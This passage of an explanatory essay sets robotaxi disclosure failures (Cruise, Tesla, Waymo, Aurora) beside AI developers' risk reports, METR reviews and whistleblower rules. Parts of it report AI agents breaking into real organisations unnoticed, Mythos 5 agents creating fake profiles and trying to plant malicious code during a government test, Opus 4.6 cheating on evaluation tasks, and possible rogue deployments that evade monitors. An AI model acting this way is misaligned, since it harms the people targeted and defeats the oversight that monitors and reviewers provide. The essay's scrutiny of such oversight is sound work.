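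By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials that day. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

One of those meetings was with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. That afternoon Cruise also sent NHTSA a written report, which had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash but left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and that a second report, ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging.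 A third report, a month after the crash, was the first to mention it, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*.

In a phone call on 3 October, Cruise told California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, that the taxi had stopped immediately on impact. The commission received the full video on 19 October, after asking for it. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video and did not correct its press statement when it learned more.

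On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the reasons that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The Public Utilities Commission called this misleading.

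Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. After interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 200,000 documents, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise did hand over the video, which suggests confusion more than a cover-up. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, even though the law firm had concentrated on the spoken briefings and the charge concerned the written report.

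| Date | Who received the money | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement reported by June 2024 | The injured pedestrian | $8 million | Her injuries |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal government, in a criminal case | $500,000 | The false record |

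SFist (2024) reported the settlement with the pedestrian, and NHTSA announced its own penalty. The three official penalties came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the nearly $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. California's share was $7,500 a day, which Carrier Management (2024) described as the maximum. At that rate, withholding information for a full year would cost a company $2.7 million. The commission's ruling had also cited a section of state law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, so 15 days could conceivably have cost $1.5 million.

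The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Fortune (2024) reported that the company cited the expense and growing competition, not the crash.

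Cruise might have lost its permits, at least for a while, even if it had been candid, because the DMV also judged its cars unsafe. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise's omissions certainly led to all three penalties, and they lost it the trust of the officials who would decide when it could return. General Motors might have closed the expensive business anyway, but it had fewer reasons to continue after Cruise spent a year off the road in California while Waymo kept driving there.

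### Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance features steer and control speed while a person watches the road. From May 2021, the company advertised them on its website as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system "designed to be able to" make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A buyer would reasonably take that sentence as a description of the car, though a designer could defend it as a statement of ambition. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), none of the cars could drive themselves in this way, either then or in December 2025, when the state ruled against Tesla.

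The judge who heard the case wrote that Tesla was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The DMV can fairly be criticised for acting slowly, but its delay does not make the names less misleading.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV decided not to suspend the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing, having already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla would keep both licences. Tesla had used a misleading name for almost five years after the advertisements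 in question began, and the ruling did not interrupt its sales.

A Miami jury was more severe. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend as they stood beside their parked car. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and so led McGee to take his eyes off the road, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025).

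In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and it added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the verdict against it.

It is hard to tell how much of this Tesla owes because of its marketing. The jurors also heard that the technology was faulty, and the plaintiffs' lawyers complained about missing evidence. Tesla had maintained that it did not have certain data from the crash, until an expert for the plaintiffs showed that the car had sent it to the company's servers. Tesla's lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy and denied hiding anything. But after the trial, Tesla argued that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, so its lawyers evidently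 thought those statements had hurt its case.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, lists the case as pending. The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla's total would fall to roughly $170 million. If it counts the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million,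 which is more than the punitive award, so Tesla's total would stay the same.

Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a collision with a fire truck, just before the case could go to a jury's decision, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). Customers who say they paid for a capability they never received have done worse than crash victims. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. They can still sue individually, but few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price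 of a software option.

Tesla also keeps some crash information from the public. Companies may ask NHTSA to treat parts of their crash reports as confidential, including the written account of what happened. Tesla did this in 2025 for crashes involving its new robotaxi service in Austin, while Waymo left its accounts public. The practice is legal, and NHTSA still sees the full text. Outsiders can count Tesla's crashes and see, for example, that a car hit a fixed object, but they cannot read the written account, which is where a report on the San Francisco crash should have described the dragging.

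### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, regularly publishes how often its driverless cars crash, how far they have driven and how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Its figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers includes crashes for which its cars were not to blame.

In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections. The breakdown is useful because a good average can hide a bad result for one group of people.

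The insurer Swiss Re took part in a separate study based on insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries. The expected numbers for human drivers were 78 and 26, so Waymo's were 88% and 92% lower.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against the reports it files with NHTSA, but they have to take the mileage from the company, and Waymo employees co-wrote both studies. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that the comparison is difficult. A new robotaxi with modern safety features should beat an average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars, and a software update can make past results a poor guide. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he adds that no company yet has enough data for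 a credible conclusion about deaths.

Koopman's main objection would apply even to perfect statistics. Suppose all cars became autonomous tomorrow and American road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim was a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that had run a red light. Few people would accept this as a success. Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. He wants companies to meet a separate minimum standard for each kind of danger, so that good results for passengers cannot make up for bad results for pedestrians.

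Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software. By then, the Austin school district had counted at least 19 such incidents and reported that some happened after Waymo had updated the cars. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. None of the buses' passengers had been hurt, so the problem barely affected Waymo's injury statistics. Waymo had also recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

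On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and published an account saying the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. NHTSA still opened an investigation. Koopman has criticised this kind of model because it starts from the moment a danger becomes visible. A careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing a school and a row of parked cars.

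These disclosures gave regulators and journalists plenty to criticise, but Waymo kept its permits, and its total driverless mileage grew almost fivefold between January 2025 and June 2026. Openness alone does not explain this. Waymo had a better crash record than Cruise, and the child in Santa Monica was far less badly hurt than the woman in San Francisco. Waymo also keeps some information secret. In 2022 it sued the California DMV to block the release of parts of a permit application, including how its cars handle certain emergencies, arguing that they were trade secrets.

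### Aurora

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, said it would not launch them without drivers until its safety case was fully closed. When the company went public in 2021, it planned to launch in late 2023. It later pushed the date back to the end of 2024, and then to April 2025 to finish its checks. At the end of January 2025, Aurora said the safety case for its Dallas–Houston route was 99% complete, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*. The first driverless deliveries began in late April, about four months after the end-of-2024 target.

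A figure such as 99% measures how much of the work is done, not how safe the truck is. If a safety case contains 500 claims, five are still open at 99%, and one of those could be that the truck stops safely when a sensor fails. Aurora was therefore right to insist on finishing the safety case.

Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer less than three weeks after announcing the launch. Paccar, the truck maker, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer was not necessary for safety and that its system remained responsible for the driving. By October 2025, the system had driven more than 100,000 miles without a human at the controls.

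Aurora kept its promise, but the promise constrained it little because Aurora itself wrote the safety case and decided when it was complete. It published the structure of the argument but not all the evidence, so outsiders would have struggled to detect a premature launch. The promise also set no condition under which Aurora would stop operating after launch. A supplier that Aurora depended on could change how the trucks operated within weeks, which suggests that a commercial partner may be better placed than the public to enforce a safety condition. Gatik, another trucking company, went further than Aurora in one respect by hiring an outside auditor to check parts of its safety case.

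### The public safety case

In *Two New Year's resolutions for developers of automated vehicles* (2016), legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed that each developer publish a "public safety case". He wanted developers to explain candidly how they define reasonable safety, how they will satisfy themselves that the system meets that definition, and how they will make sure it continues to throughout its life.

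A company with driverless delivery vans might define reasonable safety as injuring fewer people per mile than careful drivers on the same streets. It would describe the tests and driving record that persuaded it the vans met that standard, and explain which results would make it take them off the road. Such a statement would be much shorter than an engineer's safety case, and a neighbour could read it. Smith also thought that a developer whose system was too immature for such a statement should say so, since this too would be "a valuable message". He proposed this years before AI developers began to publish similar disclosures.

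Smith argues in *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* that the public should judge the company more than the technology, because people cannot evaluate software that changes every few weeks but can see whether its maker keeps its word. He describes a trustworthy company as one that markets only what it believes to be safe, is candid about its limits and failures, and makes amends when it fails. He suggests watching for early breaches of trust, such as exaggerated claims, misrepresented evidence and forced confidential settlements. He questions why anyone should believe a company that calls its system safe if it also calls that system "full self driving" when it is not.

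Trustworthiness is an imperfect substitute for evidence, because an honest company can still be wrong. A public safety case also does little good if nobody checks it. The voluntary safety assessments that companies file with NHTSA were supposed to build trust through openness, but Axios found that some read like marketing brochures.

### "Safety first"

Many companies prefer slogans. In June 2023, four months before the San Francisco crash, Cruise promised on its website that "safety never takes a backseat". Koopman argues in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that such language gradually destroys the trust it is meant to create.

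He first argues that the slogan cannot be true. No chief executive will bankrupt a company to make its cars slightly safer, and few passengers would pay $1,000 for a ride that is marginally safer than a $20 one. The public knows this, since investors put some $100 billion into the industry expecting a return. People may overlook the exaggeration while nothing goes wrong. But each new video of a robotaxi blocking a fire engine gives them reason to ask why a company that claims to put safety above everything let it happen, and the easiest answer is that the company never put safety first.

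Koopman proposes that companies instead commit to "transparently meeting the safety requirements of all our stakeholders", including pedestrians and cities as well as passengers. Each group would have its own metrics, and the company would publish the results even if they were unflattering. Once it met every requirement, it could openly weigh further safety improvements against profit.

A reader replied to Koopman's essay that aviation uses "safety first" too, and that Koopman's alternative is long and sounds like "corporate speak". Both points are reasonable, though airlines can perhaps use the slogan because people already trust their safety record. Koopman doesn't measure how slogans affect trust, and much of the public's fear of driverless cars may come from the crashes themselves. His argument still plausibly explains why Cruise had so little goodwill in October 2023.

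### What the rules require

The federal government does not license driverless cars, and companies largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. But an NHTSA order, first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, requires them to report crashes involving driverless systems. They have five days to report a crash if, for example, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes monthly.

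The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. If one company reports 20 crashes and another reports 40, the public cannot tell which crashes more often per mile unless both choose to publish their mileage, as Waymo does. NHTSA obtained this information from Cruise through a settlement that required the company to report its mileage, the number of vehicles in use, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety.

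California has more control because a driverless taxi company needs permission from two agencies. The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues a permit to carry passengers. If the DMV suspends a company's driverless permit, the company's authority to carry passengers without a driver also lapses. The commission can penalise a company that misleads it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

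In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it had to provide. Responsible managers can face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Cruise would have struggled to make that argument, because more than 100 people there knew what the report left out.

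The same Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it cannot. Calling a driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving" would be risky under this rule. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly prosecutors will apply the rule.

### What carries over to AI agents

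An AI developer that leaves out an awkward fact is more likely to get away with it than Cruise was, because car crashes are hard to hide. Cruise's crash happened on a busy street, with a victim, witnesses and a camera, and regulators knew enough to ask for a longer video. When an AI agent does something harmful, the only record may be a log on its developer's servers. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until the company told them.

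Crashes are also easier to count. Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with decades of police records on human drivers. The maker of the invoice agent could publish unauthorised payments per 1,000 tasks, but few companies publish how often their human clerks make the same mistake, and tasks vary far more than miles do. For the most serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, there are no recorded events to count.

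California ended Cruise's driverless service in the state in a day by suspending its permits. American AI developers have no equivalent permit that a regulator could suspend, although the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. In the United States, AI developers mainly face fines and lawsuits, and fines did Cruise little harm. California can fine a large AI developer at most $1 million per violation, which is less than NHTSA alone collected from Cruise, and the leading AI developers are far richer than Cruise was.

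An AI developer could easily repeat Cruise's mistake. Cruise employees thought they had disclosed the dragging because it was in the video. A developer that puts a dangerous test result deep inside a 186-page report could believe the same thing, and its readers could miss the result just as NHTSA missed the end of the recording. Stating the worst finding in a sentence at the top would take almost no effort, and nobody could later accuse the developer of leaving readers to find it themselves.

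## How can outsiders check a developer's safety statement?

When Cruise left out of its crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian, regulators could ask for the video. Readers of an AI developer's safety statement rarely have comparable evidence to ask for. The developer holds the model and the logs, chooses the tests, and writes the summary, so a statement can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

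Suppose the invoice agent makes one unauthorised payment in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 2,000 tasks would have about a 14% chance of finding no unauthorised payments (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). If the developer ran ten versions of the test while adjusting the setup, it would have a 77% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could truthfully publish. Anyone who saw all ten results would expect to find about 20 unauthorised payments. Outsiders often most need a list of the tests that the developer did not publish.

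### Anthropic's procedure for external review

An outside reviewer can see that list if the company allows it. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July, a review is required only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

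A report on a highly capable model needs no reviewer if Anthropic redacts little. The public still can't question staff or look for evidence left out of the report, so this exemption makes sense only if a reviewer's job is limited to reading what the public can't.

Reviewers must understand tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. Neither their organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy also advises against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic.

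Reviewers receive the whole report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They get it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since executives normally approve a report before the board sees it, the review may arrive after the decision it concerns. Reviewers may not reveal confidential details, such as a model's size or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

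The reviewers also describe what kind of material the company redacted, say whether they accept the stated reasons, and consider whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's. They then say whether any of the redacted material is relevant to their disagreements with the report. This last answer is the most useful to an ordinary reader because it shows whether the argument depends on something only insiders can see.

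The August 2026 risk report did not go through this procedure. Anthropic said its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research, so a review was apparently not required, and The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested one. Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed a misalignment section for METR, but their review is not a substitute because Anthropic could veto its publication, which the policy's procedure would not allow.

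### What METR found

The non-profit METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for possible future obligations.

The most detailed example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR judged Anthropic's conclusion and the four general claims supporting it as follows.

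| Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? | Is the reasoning good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Yes | Significant issues |
| Models trained this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own | Mostly | Significant issues |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such aims | Yes | Yes |
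| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Yes | Significant issues |

Anthropic's clean test results are worth less if METR's doubt about hidden aims is justified. METR expected that models could recognise the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

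METR also objected to how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had put pressure on them. Anthropic had reported the changed answers in the model's system card, but the risk report gave only the final count.

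Anthropic privately gave METR some information that was in neither document. It said that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one. None had much influence on METR's conclusions. After seeing METR's draft, Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR also recommended raising the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. The 25% sampling rate in the August report suggests some progress, though the 10% and 25% figures may not measure the same thing.

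METR (2026) was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated research. It found that the evidence did not adequately support a grade of "very low", and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the grade on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. Reviewers can therefore accept a company's conclusion even when the company has not shown that it is right.

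METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that the same section had no redactions to judge but relied heavily on evidence that was not public. Readers therefore can't use the number of redactions to judge how much material the company never put in the report.

An outside review also covers only the topics in its scope. While METR was examining sabotage and automated research that spring, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were still off on the contractor platforms, which METR had not been asked to examine.

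### Reviewers need access

METR published its review of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR got better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and none could veto the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

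Any company could still leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its private information. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing alarming results, the public would have read a report on the four that stayed. There is no sign that this happened, but readers could not rule it out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the omission highly relevant. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Companies also give METR the free model use it needs for its research. Because METR is open about these compromises, readers can allow for them, but they are hard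 to avoid while access depends on companies' goodwill.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Anthropic (2026) lists both among its outside testers, along with METR. The two governments have also published joint findings, including 2024 reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

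Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, which a non-profit usually can't. But their testing has depended on agreements with developers. No public rule seems to set what either institute must test before a release or publish afterwards. When a developer writes in a system card only that the British institute tested a model, readers can't tell which version it tested, for how long, or whether the developer waited for the results.

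The British institute has published findings that were awkward for a developer and for itself, since they suggest that government testers can also lose control of a test. On 4 August it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests, according to an oversight letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

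### What staff can report

Employees can notice things a company never shows to a reviewer. Anthropic's policy requires it to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can object if the public version misleads. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

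In California, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers at their company, if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

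Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Any of the people chatting with Anthropic's models on the contractor platforms might have noticed one answering questions it should have refused, but SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who spoke up, because it covers only employees. It also doesn't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with risk, though California's general whistleblower law may protect staff who report a crime or other breach of the law to the government.

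Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list of people covered staff can safely report to, which became a practical question in October.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

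OpenAI said that the three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

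The researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. They wrote in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies.

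In the letter, published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute between Korbak and OpenAI. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential or personal information, and Korbak may have shared something that went beyond his role. Both accounts could also be accurate, if the company's rules on information were too strict for an honest audit. An independent person with access to the messages and the rules could find out what happened and publish a conclusion without releasing the messages.

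SB 53 would probably not help with a dispute about what Korbak told METR, because METR is not one of the protected recipients. The researchers would have a stronger case if they had also raised a catastrophic danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, but nobody has publicly established that.

The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI was right to make them. The next employee assigned to help an auditor has heard that a security guard walked a predecessor out of the building, and that he says he never got the reason in writing. That gives the employee reason to answer only the questions asked. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell an auditor and letting the auditor say whether the company has followed them.

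### What comes out later

Anthropic corrected its February grade for biological and chemical weapons in August, and OpenAI's July account of who discovered the Hugging Face break-in is now disputed in California's lawsuit. Lawsuits are especially useful for checking old statements because courts can order companies to hand over documents that no reviewer saw. Tips from outsiders can also lead to corrections. In April, one such tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reported. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block biological weapons questions.

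Incidents can also undermine the reasoning behind a statement. Anthropic's August argument relies on monitors catching a model that repeatedly tries to cause harm. Mowshowitz objected that the company had failed to notice its models breaking into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The earliest break-in went undetected for about three months. A follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026) similarly complained that Anthropic had given no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic might answer that the incidents happened during tests that ran outside the monitoring its argument depends on, but it would then need to show which of its other activities also run outside that monitoring.

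The delay also weakens some of METR's evidence. In March, METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If break-ins can go unnoticed for three months, a few weeks without a known incident are only mildly reassuring. This does not overturn METR's verdict, which had other support.

Waiting for later evidence works fairly well for harms that are small, frequent and visible. If the developer of the invoice agent published a false error rate, customers would discover this from their bank statements within weeks. But if a developer were wrong about the risk of a catastrophe, outsiders might find out only when the catastrophe happened.

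### Should the law require auditors?

ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to start with a press report, a whistleblower or an attorney general's suspicion, so the group expects the state to catch only fairly egregious cases. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes the approach more favourably, as empowering government to verify companies' claims. The difference is mostly about timing, because the state can investigate once it suspects a violation, but nobody routinely checks compliance before then.

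Campaigners want to make outside checks compulsory. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls on Congress to require third-party evaluation, citing METR's pilot. Accreditation would strengthen Illinois's yearly audits by having a public body set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their licence if necessary. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI models.

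An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, because it wants to be hired again. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A model's hidden aims are harder to measure than pollution, but a regulator could adopt the same payment and assignment rules without solving that problem.

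Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A small team at METR drafted its review of Opus 4.6 in two weeks, though the review covered only one kind of risk from one model. A full audit would take much longer but would still cost little compared with training a frontier model. The expense would be harder for smaller companies to bear, which is a reason to limit the duty by company size, as Illinois does. Frequent policy changes are a harder problem. Anthropic has changed its policy so often this year that a yearly auditor would have to work out which version applied on which day.

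The most serious objection to outside audits is that too few people are qualified to do them. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, ran the four-company pilot and audited OpenAI's break-in. If its methods miss a type of problem, all of that work may have missed it. Many others who understand these systems well work for the developers or may want to. Licensing too many auditors too soon could give careless reviews official approval.

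Legislators could start with facts that more people are qualified to check. An auditor could check whether the safety filters ran on every platform, whether the company reported every run of a test, and whether it counted survey answers correctly. These checks don't require judging whether a model is scheming. A competent security auditor might well have found the gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms without knowing any biology.

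### Judging a statement

Until such audits exist, readers have to do some of the checking themselves. They can do most of this by asking six questions, applied here to Anthropic's August report.

| Question | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
|---|---|
| What does it cover, and what does it leave out? | It covers public models and the unreleased Model 2. The misalignment grade excludes honest mistakes, and cyberattacks are not one of the main threats. |
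| How old is the evidence? | The report covers the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August. |
| Which tests are missing? | Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that precede a release. |
| What is redacted, and why? | Among other things, a whole incident that the Claude model reviewing the draft thought Anthropic could have described in abstract form. |
| Who reviewed it, and could the company stop them publishing? | The company's staff and a Claude model did. The Trust had not requested an outside review. |
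| What finding would show that it is wrong? | Evidence that the models can secretly undermine the company's oversight. |

A gap in one row is not a reason to reject a statement. Anthropic's report is stronger for answering the last question. If nothing that could happen would count against a developer's claim that its agent is safe, the reader learns nothing about the agent's safety from the claim.
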